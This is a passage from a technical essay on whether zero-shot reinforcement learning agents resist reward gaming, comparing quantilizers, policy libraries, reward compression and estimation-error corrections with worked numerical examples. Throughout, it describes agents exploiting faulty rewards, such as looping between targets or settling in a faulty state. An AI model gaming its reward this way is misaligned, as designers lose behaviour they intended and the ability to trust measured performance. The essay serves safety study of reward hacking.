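Knowing the agent's exact return is not enough to establish that it is safe either. An honest policy close to its best could earn 38.1, but so could an agent that exploits the loophole clumsily. The quantilizer in the table also averages 38.1 if the 99 honest policies in its top 1% earn 38 on average and the gaming policy earns 48. A return of 38.1 is about four-fifths of the optimum, roughly the score that Touati and colleagues measured for their best zero-shot method relative to a conventional agent. The quantilizer's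 expected harm is 10. The clumsy agent games every time, so its harm is 1,000 if its gaming does as much damage as the best gaming policy.

A *satisficer*, which accepts any option above a chosen threshold, has the same problem. With a threshold of 28, it can still accept the policy that earns 48. MIRI mentions a more direct failure, in which a satisficing agent builds a maximiser because that is an effective way to reach the threshold.

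Random mistakes do not necessarily keep an agent away from a loophole. Everitt and colleagues give a counterexample with two states. The safe state has a true reward just below 1, while the corrupt state has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One action leads to the safe state and all the others lead to the corrupt one. They consider two common types of randomised agent. The first usually takes the action that looks best but sometimes takes a random one, and the second is more likely to take actions it values more highly. Both spend nearly all their time in the corrupt state, because it looks slightly better and most random actions lead there. A quantilizing agent that chooses between the two states, instead of between the actions, spends half its time in the safe one.

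In this example, making more mistakes does not reduce gaming, because gaming is easier than behaving well. The same could be true of a zero-shot agent whose errors make its actions less precise. Those errors would stop it from exploiting a loophole that requires precision, but not one that most careless behaviour would trigger.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), which examines reward gaming in training, selection and prompt design, argues more generally that a limit provides guarantees only about the quantity it controls. It compares a KL penalty, which discourages an agent's probabilities from moving away from those of a reference, with an edit budget, which limits how much a developer can change a prompt. The KL penalty acts on behaviour directly, whereas with an edit budget someone still has to test how the edits affect behaviour. The paper also warns against assuming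 that it is safe to stop when the proxy reward plateaus, since the true reward may have started to fall earlier. A shortfall in score is a weaker basis for safety than either restriction, because it is only a measurement of the result, and very different behaviour can produce the same result.

### Choosing from a small library of policies

Of the sources of shortfall, a limited set of stored policies is most like quantilization. Suppose an agent draws n policies independently from a base distribution, estimates the return of each on the new reward, and follows the one with the highest estimate throughout. The agent can choose a policy only if it is among the n draws, which has probability at most n times the policy's base probability. So the agent's expected harm is at most n times that of the base distribution. With n = 100 and the earlier base harm of 0.1, this bound is 10, the same as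 for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

This bound holds even if the agent's estimates are wrong, because an agent that badly overestimates some policies can still choose only from those it drew. An agent built this way would also have a shortfall, because the best of 100 policies is usually worse than the best of all policies. The limited draw would cause both the shortfall and the protection. This is the clearest case in which an imperfect zero-shot agent could count as a mild optimiser.

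Real agents' stored policies, however, are not samples of ordinary, trusted behaviour. In the analysis by Di Ventura and colleagues, each stored policy is optimal for some other weighted combination of the agent's features. A policy that maximises speed may be dangerous in a house full of people, whatever reward it is later reused for. If 1 in 20 such policies did 1,000 units of harm and the rest did none, the base harm would be 50. With a library of 20, the limit would be 20 times that, or 1,000. This is as much harm as the worst policy does, so the limit would guarantee nothing.

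A fixed library also changes the meaning of the bound, because the agent doesn't make a new random choice each time, as a quantilizer does. In the earlier example, about 1% of libraries with 100 policies would contain the gaming policy. An agent with one of these libraries would choose that policy every time it received that reward, and the other agents never would. The average harm across all possible agents would still be below 10, but a developer who builds one agent and uses it repeatedly may have one that always games that reward.

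The agent's method of combining its policies, called *generalized policy improvement*, removes the bound altogether, because it compares the policies afresh in every state:

chosen action in s = the action a with the largest value of maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

Here Qᵢ is the Q function of stored policy i. The agent may switch between stored policies from one state to the next, so its behaviour may not resemble any one of them.

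Everitt and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which an agent earned a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. A made-up version of the game shows how switching between policies could produce such a loop. Two targets are five steps apart, each hit earns a reward of 1, and a hit target becomes active again only when the boat hits the other one. The agent has two stored policies. One goes to the left target and stays there, and the other goes to the right target and stays there.

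Just after the boat hits the left target, the policy that stays there is worth nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the other policy is worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so the agent heads right. When it hits the right target, the left one becomes active again and the agent turns back, repeating this loop forever. Counting from a hit, each stored policy earns 1 and the loop earns 1 + 0.9⁵ + 0.9¹⁰ + … ≈ 2.44.

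Neither stored policy contains the loop. If both are harmless, choosing one and keeping to it does no harm, and the n-fold bound is correctly zero. Generalized policy improvement still produces gaming by combining the two policies.

This method still cannot find some loopholes. At each decision, it values an action as if the agent would follow a single stored policy from then on, so it will miss a loophole that pays off only after several switches if none of the early switches looks worthwhile on its own. A small library of policies restricts the search further. But how much protection this gives depends on the particular policies and loophole, and nobody has derived a limit on the harm.

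Even the n-fold limit would weaken as developers improved the agent. Di Ventura and colleagues expect the loss from an incomplete library to shrink as developers add policies, but each added policy raises n. Universal successor features and FB representations replace the finite library with a policy for every task vector, so they have no small n to provide a bound. A developer could restore the bound by sampling a fixed number of policies from trusted behaviour and committing to one for a whole episode, but the agent would then lose the extra return it gets from switching between policies.

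### Google DeepMind's assessment

That drawback is one reason why Google DeepMind's safety researchers do not expect to rely on limited optimisation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) discusses limited optimisation among designs that could prevent reward gaming even when overseers fail to notice the gaming during training. The paper traces the idea to the intuition that an agent needs more optimisation pressure to discover how to game a reward than to discover the desired behaviour. The same intuition is the main reason to think a zero-shot agent's shortfall might limit reward gaming.

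For a quantilizer, the intuition is that gaming policies are much rarer in the base distribution than good honest ones. Suppose every gaming policy outscores every honest one. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then game the reward 1% of the time if 1 policy in 10,000 were a gaming policy, but always if 1 in 50 were. Whether weak optimisation helps therefore depends on how hard the loophole is to find. A zero-shot agent might find some loopholes easily, because it learns a wide range of behaviour before it receives the reward.

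Shah and colleagues' main objection is that quantilization reduces performance. It restricts the agent's planning and execution on every task, including tasks whose reward is accurate, so they do not expect the added safety to justify the lost performance. In the example, without the loophole, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would earn about 35, while the best policy would earn 40. Similarly, they argue that reducing exploration during training can keep an agent from discovering how to game its reward, but also gives it fewer chances to find creative solutions that the developers would welcome.

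A zero-shot agent's lower performance on accurate rewards does not answer the objection, because it does not come with the limit on the density ratio that quantilization provides. Any protection it did provide would require no further loss of performance if developers already accept the lower performance in exchange for immediate adaptation to new tasks.

Shah and colleagues also consider alternatives to limiting the strength of optimisation. One makes the agent act as though it were uncertain about some aspects of the world. Another limits how far into the future its training rewards can reach, which removes the incentive to make elaborate plans to exploit a loophole. This may leave the agent unable to plan over long periods, so some versions add approval from an overseer who judges whether each step looks sensible. Shah and colleagues report that short-horizon training with approval has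 prevented multi-step reward gaming in agents based on language models. They note that most of the other approaches remain untested in frontier AI systems, although researchers have tried quantilization on smaller problems.

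## Lost reward detail: full optimisation of a simplified reward

A zero-shot agent acts on the task vector z, so a fault in the reward can influence the agent only through z. Whether compression protects the agent from a particular fault depends on what information about the reward z keeps.

### What the task vector keeps

An invented building with two rooms shows how reward detail is lost. Each room has five states, all ten states are equally common in the data, and the agent can walk to any state and stay there. The agent's representation has one feature per room, which is 1 inside the room and 0 outside, much like the blocks that Di Ventura and colleagues used in Four Rooms. Every state in room A has a reward of 1. Every state in room B should have a reward of 0, but a faulty sensor gives one of them a reward of 4.

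To compute z, the agent multiplies each feature by the reward and averages over the ten states. This gives 5/10 = 0.5 for room A and 4/10 = 0.4 for room B. Each room holds half the data, so dividing by one half gives the average reward in each room, which is 1 for A and 0.8 for B. These averages are the projected reward, the closest match to the true reward, in mean squared error, that the two features can express.

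The rewards of the five states in room B split into two parts:

(0, 0, 0, 0, 4) = (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8) + (−0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, 3.2)

The first part is the projected reward. The second part sums to zero over the room, so it is uncorrelated with the features and contributes nothing to z. The agent therefore treats it as zero, although only this part contains the location of the faulty state.

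The zero-shot agent compares 1 with 0.8 and goes to room A, as the designer wanted, where it earns 1 per step. A full optimiser goes to the faulty state and earns 4 per step, so the zero-shot agent earns 75% less.

Touati and Ollivier proved a general version of this. Suppose that B is fixed, that F is flexible enough and fits the successor measures as well as B allows for every z, and that the data cover all states and actions. Then, for any bounded reward, the agent's policy is exactly optimal for the projection of that reward onto B. Any loss of the original reward is therefore due to the difference between that reward and its projection. Real FB agents learn F and B together and imperfectly, so they only approximate this result.

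The averages depend on how often each state occurs in the data. If half the records from room B came from the faulty state, the room's average would be 2, and the agent would go there. So compression hides faults that are rare in the data, but these faults may still be easy to find or reach.

Compression also has less effect on behaviour when the agent cannot stay in one place. If some mechanism kept it moving evenly around room B, it would collect 0.8 per step, exactly as the projected reward predicts, and a full optimiser could not collect more there. Only a policy precise enough to spend more time in the faulty state than in the others can gain from the hidden part of the reward.

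### Blurring is not erasing

An FB agent learns its features, which need not correspond to rooms. Touati and Ollivier expect these features to blur local detail, though they offer this as an intuition and state that they have no rigorous result. They reason that when only a few dimensions are available to approximate the successor measure, training favours patterns that persist over many steps, such as which part of a maze the agent is in, over patterns that change from one step to the next.

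Their experiments support it. In a maze with four rooms, the reward was 1 at a goal cell and 0 everywhere else. With d = 75 dimensions, the predicted values were concentrated around the goal, but with d = 25 they spread over the surrounding cells. The agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to the goal, where it earned nothing. In the robot arm task and *Ms. Pacman*, success rates rose with d, and the best agents matched conventional agents trained to reach goals.

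An agent that stops one cell short of a loophole might not trigger it, but the loophole has still determined its behaviour. Touati and Ollivier's evaluation policies also took occasional random actions, which could move an agent into the last cell.

In a more exact example of how a narrow reward survives compression, twelve positions are arranged like a clock face. They are equally common in the data, and the only features are the sine and cosine of the angle. The reward is 1 at 3 o'clock and 0 elsewhere, so the projected reward is a smooth wave with its crest at 3 o'clock and its trough at 9 o'clock. The agent walks to 3 o'clock and stays there, as a full optimiser would. This works even though the reward is confined to one position and the representation has only two dimensions, because no other position is rewarded.

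Suppose the designer intends a reward of 1 at 12 o'clock, and a fault adds a reward of 2 at 3 o'clock. The two waves combine into one that peaks just past 2 o'clock. The agent therefore settles at 2 o'clock, where both the proxy and the intended reward are zero, so it neither games the reward nor does its job. With a fault of 5, the peak is closest to 3 o'clock, and the agent exploits the fault fully. The reward values are invented, but the agent's positions follow directly from the projection.

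Penalties can also survive compression. Touati and Ollivier steered agents around forbidden places using features detailed enough to separate those places from their surroundings, and the user could choose the size of the penalty. It would therefore be wrong to assume that compression always removes a narrow penalty or fault.

### The best policy for all rewards that share a task vector

Many reward functions produce the same z. In the two-room building, the fault could be in any of room B's five states without changing z, so the agent has to follow the same policy in all five cases.

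In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier (2025) gives a general description of the policies that would maximise a zero-shot agent's average return over many tasks, which is the usual measure of its performance. Defining this average requires a *prior*, a probability distribution over the rewards that the agent might receive. For each z, the best policy has the highest average return over the rewards that produce that z, weighted by their probability under the prior.

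Because a fixed policy's return is linear in the reward, the average can move inside the sum, where M(s) is the policy's discounted time in state s:

average return = average of Σ M(s) · r(s) = Σ M(s) · (average of r(s))

The sums run over all states s, and the averages over all rewards r that share z. The right-hand side is the policy's return on the average reward function, so a policy has the highest average return exactly when it is optimal for that function. This result is Ollivier's Proposition 2, and it holds for any way of compressing rewards, including methods that do not use weighted sums of features.

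Suppose the fault of 4 in the building is equally likely to be in each of room B's five states. The average reward is then 0.8 in every state of the room. A policy that stays in one of those states earns 4 per step under one of the five possible rewards and nothing under the other four, so it also averages 0.8. A policy that stays in room A earns 1 per step under all five, so the best response to z is to stay there and avoid the fault.

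That conclusion depends on the prior. Ollivier shows that the average reward equals the projected reward if the prior is *white noise*, which makes rewards in different states independent. This justifies successor features, which use the projected reward, but also means they implicitly rely on that prior. For FB agents, he recommends training the policies directly on the projected reward instead of deriving them from F, as the standard method does. The two approaches agree only if F is perfect.

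A different prior can remove the blur. Suppose that each possible task is to reach a single target state, and that no two states have the same features. Then z identifies the target, so only one reward in the prior produces that z, and the average is that reward. Ollivier uses this case to show that his result for white noise does not extend to all priors.

The prior could also lead the agent to a fault. Suppose the designers know from experience that the fault in room B is in one particular state 60% of the time, and in each of the other four 10% of the time. They build these probabilities into the prior. The room's average is still 0.8, so z does not change, but the average reward in the most likely state is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The best policy for this z now goes straight to that state. Training on realistic rewards that include faults could therefore teach an agent where faults tend to be,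 because faulty reward counts towards the objective like any other reward. This is an inference from Proposition 2, and Ollivier does not discuss it.

### Why uncertainty does not make the agent cautious

Ollivier points out that averaging over many possible rewards still produces "sharp" policies rather than cautious ones, in the sense that each policy is optimal for some particular reward. If the agent can reach the state with the highest average reward, it goes straight there and stays. Entropy regularisation, a common technique that rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied, would add randomness to the policy, but uncertainty about the reward adds none. This remains true even if the calculation of z is noisy.

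This is because the average return doesn't reflect how much the return varies from one possible reward to another. If the fault in room B were 6 instead of 4, the average reward in each of its states would be 1.2. A policy that stays in one of those states would earn nothing for four of the five possible rewards, while room A would give a reward of 1 for certain. Even so, the optimal policy would choose room B. Ollivier notes that adding a variance penalty to the objective would change this result.

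The uncertainty Ollivier considers is also limited. It is about which of several reward functions produced z, since compression loses the information needed to tell them apart, and not about whether the reward function expresses what the designer wants. Ollivier says that zero-shot methods assume the user can specify the reward exactly at test time. Where that fails, he suggests fine-tuning, or methods that train an agent to keep learning from the rewards it receives. Either would help an agent learn more about the proxy reward without revealing that the proxy is wrong.

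Sharp policies can also change abruptly. Touati and Ollivier observe that raising the reward for one action from just below to just above that of another barely changes the best possible return, but can completely change where the agent goes. In the building, the agent never enters room B when a fault of 4.9 gives it an average of 0.98, but always enters when a fault of 5.1 gives it an average of 1.02. A designer who tested the agent with the smaller fault would see perfect behaviour and no warning of the switch.

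### One feature, two destinations

Ollivier works out the most extreme case of compression, in which the agent has only one feature and z is a single number. He assumes that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that the discount factor is close to 1, so travel time hardly matters. The prior can be white noise or any other Gaussian distribution, including one in which nearby states tend to have similar rewards.

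With one feature, the agent has only two policies. It goes to the state where the feature is highest if z is positive, and to the state where the feature is lowest if z is negative. Training to maximise the average return then raises the feature at the first state and lowers it at the second. Ollivier calls this a "rich-get-richer" process. It ends with a feature that is large and positive in one state, large and negative in another, and zero everywhere else.

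An agent with this feature compares the reward in two states and goes to the one with the higher reward. It ignores the reward everywhere else. If the prior makes nearby rewards similar, training produces a feature that compares two states far apart, because two neighbouring states would give almost the same information.

Such an agent has a large shortfall. With ten states whose rewards are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the better of two states has an average reward of 0.56 and the best of all ten has an average of 1.54, so the agent gets about 37% of what a full optimiser would. If a randomly chosen state has a large fault, the agent has a 20% chance of including it in the two it compares. It then goes to the faulty state and exploits it as fully as any maximiser would. Otherwise, the fault does not affect its choice.

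This protection resembles that of a small library containing only two policies. It holds only if the location of the fault is unrelated to the two states that training selects. It also disappears as developers add features. Ollivier regards such narrow features as undesirable and proposes mixing several types of prior, because sparse rewards that could appear anywhere require features that respond everywhere.

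### Which faults and penalties the average hides

We can now compare a zero-shot agent with a maximiser and a quantilizer in the two-room building. The quantilizer chooses one of the ten states to stay in by sampling from the top 40% of a uniform base distribution, breaking ties at random. The zero-shot agent chooses the room with the higher average. Its projected reward is the same in every state of that room, so it settles in one of them at random.

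In the first three cases, the designer values each state in room A at 1 and each state in room B at 0, and the faults affect only the proxy. In the last case, the proxy is accurate. The reward is 0 in room B and 1 in room A, except in one dangerous state in room A, where it is −3. The last three columns give the average intended reward per step once the agent has settled.

| Proxy reward | Average in A | Average in B | Maximiser | Zero-shot agent | Quantilizer |
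|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault of 4 in one state of B | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Fault of 6 in one state of B | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Fault of 2 in three states of B | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Penalty of −3 in one state of A | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

With a fault of 4, the zero-shot agent does better than the quantilizer, which picks the faulty state a quarter of the time. When the fault grows to 6, the quantilizer's risk stays the same, because it uses only the ranking of the states and the faulty one already ranked first. The zero-shot agent now enters room B every time. Its average proxy reward there is 1.2 out of a possible 6, and this 80% shortfall is larger than in the first case but no longer protects against the fault.

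In room B, the agent usually settles in a state where both rewards are zero. It then gets less proxy reward than it predicted, so this is not reward gaming by the definitions in the first section. A faulty reward can thus make an agent fail even when the agent does not manage to exploit it.

The third case spreads the fault over three states. Each gives a reward of only 2, but together they raise the room's average as much as a single fault of 6. Blurring gives no protection against such broad errors. A reward for speed when the designer wanted care is wrong in almost every state, and averaging neighbouring states leaves it just as wrong. The quantilizer also does badly in the third case, since three of the four states it keeps are faulty.

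In the last case, the designer specifies the danger correctly, but compression removes it from the reward that the zero-shot agent optimises. The maximiser goes to room A and stays in a safe state. The zero-shot agent also goes to room A, because 0.2 is more than 0, but it cannot distinguish the dangerous state from the others. It settles in the dangerous state one time in five and then receives −3 at every step.

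A harsher penalty of −5 would lower the average reward in room A to −0.2, so the agent would avoid the whole room, including its four safe states. The penalty needed to keep the agent out depends on the rewards in the room's other states. If each safe state gave a reward of 10 instead of 1, a penalty of −30 would still leave an average of 2, and the agent would enter.

Blurring therefore helps when a fault is rare in the data and too small to change which region has the higher average. It does harm when a rare penalty marks a dangerous spot in an otherwise attractive region. The second case may be common, since designers often add penalties to rule out specific dangers, but nobody appears to have measured how often either occurs.

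Blurring also helps when the user supplies a sample of rewards instead of a formula. The sample may be small or noisy, and Touati and Ollivier point out that a perfect FB agent would then follow the optimal policy for a reward that is zero everywhere except in the sampled states. It would overfit the sample, as a neural network can overfit its training data. A smaller d reduces this effect because the features force the agent to generalise from the sampled states to others.

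If the other quantities stay the same, the loss from a limited sample in their bound is proportional to √(d/N), where N is the number of reward samples. Reducing d from 100 to 25 would halve this part of the loss, as would collecting four times as many samples. Averaging tends to cancel random errors in individual rewards, but not a systematic fault, which occurs every time someone samples the affected state.

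### Choosing features that omit known faults

A defender of the blurring hypothesis might reply that designers could choose features that preserve the penalties they care about and omit variables open to manipulation. Touati and Ollivier did something similar in *Ms. Pacman* when they trained B on the player's position alone.

The proposal has an advantage when many people will give rewards to the same agent. Suppose a camera reading is easy to fake. If the developer left the reading out of B before pretraining, the agent could not represent any reward for faking it, whoever wrote the reward. The developer would then not need to check every later reward for this mistake.

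Omitting a variable from B gives less protection against reward gaming if that variable is correlated with one that B retains. Suppose that B contains only which room the agent is in, that the reward is 1 in the left room and 0.8 in the right room, and that a camera glitch adds 10 to the reward in 2% of all records. If the glitch is equally common in both rooms, it raises both averages by 0.2 and the agent still prefers the left room. If it occurs only in the right room, it affects 4% of that room's records and raises its average by 0.4, to 1.2. The agent then goes to the right room because of a camera reading that B was supposed to exclude.

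Omitting a variable also removes penalties that depend on it, as with the ghosts in *Ms. Pacman*. Designers who left out the camera reading could not penalise the agent for covering the camera, unless another feature recorded that. The agent could still use the camera as a means to another end, because F takes the full state as input and the agent can therefore learn how covering the camera affects everything that B includes.

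The reply also assumes that designers know which variables are open to manipulation. If they know exactly where a fault is and how large it is, it is simpler to subtract it from the reward. Because z is linear in the reward, this cancels the fault's effect on z exactly, even if the features cannot distinguish the faulty state from its neighbours. Choosing features is most useful when designers know what kind of fault to expect but not where it will appear. If nobody anticipated the fault, the agent's only protection is whatever blurring its features happen to provide.

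Developers are also working to reduce that blurring. Ollivier describes a method that compresses the reward in two stages, using a rough task vector from the first to choose more precise features for the second. In theory, two stages are enough to represent any mapping from rewards to task vectors. In the building, the first stage might record only the room averages, and the second could use features that separate the states within a room. The agent could then avoid the dangerous state in room A, and it could also find the faulty one in room B.

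## Estimation errors: maximising selects what the agent overrates

Even if the task vector kept every detail of the reward, the agent would still choose actions by their estimated values, and some of those estimates are wrong. The errors do not cancel out, because the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. An action can have the highest estimate because it is good or because the agent overrates it.

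### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Suppose that three options are all worth exactly 0, and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. An analyst who picks that option and expects its estimated value will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment grows with the number of options, to about 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

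In this example the choice itself does no damage, since all the options are equally good. To see when it does, Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values are a fixed distance apart. The table uses the values from their correction (Smith and Winkler 2007), because an error in the simulation made their original figures for the disappointment too low.

| Gap between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
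|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The agent usually picks the best option when the gaps between the options' true values are large compared with its estimation errors, but its choice depends mostly on the errors when the gaps are small.

The agent's choice gets much worse if some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose an agent has nine familiar actions, each worth 1, and estimates them with an error of 0.1. It also has one unfamiliar action, which is worth 0 and which it estimates with an error of 2. The highest of the nine familiar estimates averages about 1.15, and the estimate for the unfamiliar action is higher about 28% of the time. With ten unfamiliar actions instead of one, the agent chooses an unfamiliar action about 96% of the time. It then predicts a value of about 3.1 for its choice, which is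 worth 0.04 on average.

An agent that picked one of the nineteen actions at random would average 0.47. The maximiser does worse than this because it is so effective at finding high estimates, and the highest estimates are among the unreliable ones. Weaker optimisation would reduce a shortfall that arises this way, whereas a quantilizer's shortfall grows as optimisation weakens.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate for its reliability before comparing them, using what *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, identifies as hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In the simplest version, the agent starts with a prior expectation for every action and moves from there towards the estimate, by a smaller amount if the estimate is noisy:

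adjusted value = prior + (prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)) × (estimate − prior)

With a prior mean of 0.5 and a prior variance of 0.25, a familiar action with an estimate of 1.15 has an adjusted value of 1.13. An unfamiliar action with an estimate of 3 falls to 0.65, so the agent chooses the familiar one. But the formula requires a measure of how noisy each estimate is, which a standard FB agent lacks. Its single function F returns numbers with no indication of their uncertainty, whether an action is common in the data or absent from it.

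Errors can also be systematic, and collecting more of the same data does not remove them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a predictive model is accurate and well calibrated on historical data with randomly assigned treatments, and the analyst tests it on held-out data. The analyst then chooses the treatment with the best predicted outcome. In one version, the model predicts that this treatment will achieve 75% of the best achievable outcome, but it achieves nothing. The model was accurate on average over the historical treatments, but optimising over its predictions led the analyst to a treatment for which it was badly wrong.

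### How overrated actions enter FB training

This problem can affect an FB agent both when it picks actions at test time and throughout pretraining. Each training update revises the prediction for a recorded action in a state s using the prediction for the next state s′ and the action the agent's own policy would choose there. Jeen and colleagues explain that this chosen action need not be in the dataset. If the agent overrates an unrecorded action in s′, the error becomes part of the target for the recorded action in s and then spreads to earlier states.

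An invented environment with a single state shows how far such an error can grow. The recorded action earns nothing and leads back to the same state. An unrecorded action is worthless too, but the network has no data on it and always estimates it at 1 more than the recorded action. At γ = 0.9, each update gives

new estimate of the recorded action = 0.9 × (old estimate + 1)

The estimate starts at 0, rises to 0.9, then 1.71, and settles at 9, while the estimate for the unrecorded action settles at 10. The true value of both is 0, so the loop has multiplied the original error by ten. If the network instead overrated the unrecorded action by 20%, each update would multiply the estimate by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and any positive estimate would grow without limit. An FB agent trains on predicted visits rather than values, but the same loop can inflate its predictions of how often it will reach rewarding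 states.

The usual substitutes for an exact maximum do not prevent the agent from selecting actions it overrates. According to Di Ventura and colleagues, FB implementations in continuous action spaces use either a network that learns to output high-valued actions or a *softmax*, which makes an action's probability rise exponentially with its estimated value. Suppose nine familiar actions have estimates of 1 and one unfamiliar action has an estimate of 3. With the standard exponential weights, the softmax gives the unfamiliar action a 45% probability.

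An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot try the overrated action, observe the poor result and lower its estimate, as an agent that acts during training would. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that collects this missing experience. It trains several F networks with a single B, and treats disagreement between the networks about a policy's value as a sign that it lacks data. The networks share one B because F and B can change together without changing the predictions, which would make F networks trained with separate Bs hard to compare. The agent then follows the policy whose value is most uncertain and adds the results to its training data. On several simulated control tasks, it needed considerably less data than agents with other exploration strategies to reach good zero-shot performance.

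Extra experience after pretraining may not help as much. In his thesis, Jeen let pretrained agents keep learning in the environment for 250,000 more steps, and no method consistently improved on its score at the end of pretraining.

### Penalising unrecorded actions

Jeen and colleagues studied the effect on simulated robots and a maze, using three datasets from a public benchmark. RND comes from an agent rewarded for reaching states it found hard to predict, DIAYN from an agent that learned a set of distinguishable skills, and RANDOM from random behaviour. Conventional agents learn best from RND and worst from RANDOM, so the researchers used this order as a rough measure of dataset quality.

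The curse explains the earlier finding that predicted values in the maze rose as the dataset became smaller or less varied, because such datasets leave more actions unrecorded.

In a second maze experiment, the researchers removed every leftward action from the RND data and tested whether the agent could reach two goals from the upper left corner. The remaining data contained everything needed to reach both, but the standard FB agent reached neither, because it overrated the removed actions.

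Their remedy follows *conservative Q-learning* (CQL), a method for conventional agents that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data. The first variant, the value-conservative VC-FB, adds a penalty to the training objective. Leaving out a term that keeps the first group of actions varied, it is

penalty = α × (average F·z for actions the agent rates highly − average F·z for recorded actions)

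Training reduces this penalty by lowering the first average and raising the second. An action that is highly rated and recorded appears in both averages, so the two effects largely cancel. An action that is highly rated but unrecorded appears only in the first, so its value falls. The agent draws z at random during training, so the penalty applies across all tasks. Jeen and colleagues found that a fixed α made the results fragile, so they adjusted it during training. With this penalty, the agent reached both goals in the maze without leftward actions.

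The second variant, the measure-conservative MC-FB, replaces z in the penalty with B of a recorded state. This lowers the predicted number of visits to recorded states after an unrecorded action, so the agent in effect assumes that an unknown action leads nowhere. Jeen and colleagues justify this by assuming that rewards are never negative, so that fewer visits always mean a lower value. The assumption fails if a designer uses negative rewards to rule out dangers. If every recorded action carried some risk of a −10 reward, an unrecorded action that seemed to lead nowhere would have a predicted value of 0, and the agent would prefer it. This is an inference from the formula, and the experiments did not test it.

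The next table gives average scores over 17 tasks, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

| Training data | FB | MC-FB | VC-FB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 transitions from each dataset | 99 | 136 | 148 |
| Full datasets | 256 | 271 | 267 |
| Full RND only | 389 | 396 | 390 |
| Full RANDOM only | 111 | 133 | 131 |

With small datasets, MC-FB scored 37% more than FB, and VC-FB scored 49% more. They beat a conventional CQL agent trained on the true rewards by 11% and 20%. The gains were largest on the small RND dataset, where VC-FB scored 2.5 times as much as FB. With the full datasets the advantage nearly disappeared, presumably because the data already included more of the actions the agent might choose.

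On two other simulated robots, each with three datasets from agents trained on a single task, FB earned 10% of the CQL agent's score overall. The conservative versions, MC-FB and VC-FB, raised that to roughly 56% and 68%, recovering much of the loss but not all of it.

These experiments also show that a relative shortfall can be misleading. FB's absolute score was 61% lower on the small datasets than on the full ones, but it still earned 80% of the strongest conventional agent's score, about the same proportion as before. The ratio barely changed because the conventional agent learned from the same poor data and its score fell too.

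### Later repairs

*Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, 2025) found that conservative penalties leave much of the error in place. The paper examined the predicted visits of trained FB and MC-FB agents on two walking-robot tasks. Many predictions were enormous, and a considerable number were negative, which is impossible for a count of visits. MC-FB's predictions were more plausible than FB's but still badly biased.

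A developer can use impossible predictions like these to detect model error before the agent acts. A predicted return above the highest reward divided by 1 − γ is also impossible. These checks can't detect reward gaming, because a correct prediction of a high return from a loophole doesn't violate any such limit.

Their own method, BREEZE, targets the cause of the loop. During training, it learns a separate estimate of the best value achievable in the next state with recorded actions, and uses this in place of the value of the agent's preferred action there. The loss penalises an estimate 99 times as heavily for being too low as for being too high, so the estimate ends up close to the value of the best recorded action, and the agent never has to evaluate an unrecorded one.

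BREEZE produces several candidate actions with a *diffusion model*, a network that generates examples by gradually removing noise. The model learns to produce actions like those in the data, with more weight on those with high estimated values. The agent then takes the candidate with the highest F·z. BREEZE also uses more elaborate networks for F and B. Merely enlarging the original networks brought no measurable improvement.

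These are the scores on two of the robots for agents trained on RND data:

| Robot and data | FB | VC-FB | MC-FB | BREEZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, full | 661 | 653 | 659 | 693 |
| Walker, 100,000 transitions | 264 | 350 | 287 | 525 |
| Quadruped, full | 671 | 609 | 684 | 725 |
| Quadruped, 100,000 transitions | 176 | 233 | 123 | 474 |

Across the twelve combinations of robot and dataset, BREEZE scored highest of these four methods in eleven of the small-data tests and in every full-data test. The full-data scores are the best that each method reached at any point in training. They overstate how well all four would do in practice, because a developer without test rewards would not know when to stop training. VC-FB scored below plain FB in ten of the twelve full-data tests, often by less than the variation between runs. Jeen and colleagues had found that conservatism did not reduce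 scores on large datasets, so it remains unclear whether it does.

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin et al., 2026) leaves pretraining unchanged and corrects the choice of z afterwards. Its method, ZOL, starts from the usual task vector and adjusts it step by step to increase the predicted return. An unrestricted search could again suffer from the optimizer's curse, since it would favour whichever z the agent overrates most. ZOL therefore estimates the ratio of how often the policy for each z would visit each recorded state and action to how often they occur in the data. It subtracts a penalty from the predicted return when these ratios vary widely and another when z moves far from its starting point.

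On 16 simulated tasks, ZOL raised FB's average score from 592.5 to 627.2, a gain of 5.9%. The paper reports 10% because it averages the percentage gains on individual tasks, and a few tasks with low initial scores account for much of that figure. On a set of harder navigation and manipulation tasks, the success rate rose only from 0.45 to 0.47.

When the researchers ran the search for more steps, returns fell slightly, which they describe as consistent with over-optimisation. The agent was presumably finding task vectors that scored higher under its own networks but worked less well in the environment. Penalising the ratios too heavily also reduced performance, because it made the agent too conservative.

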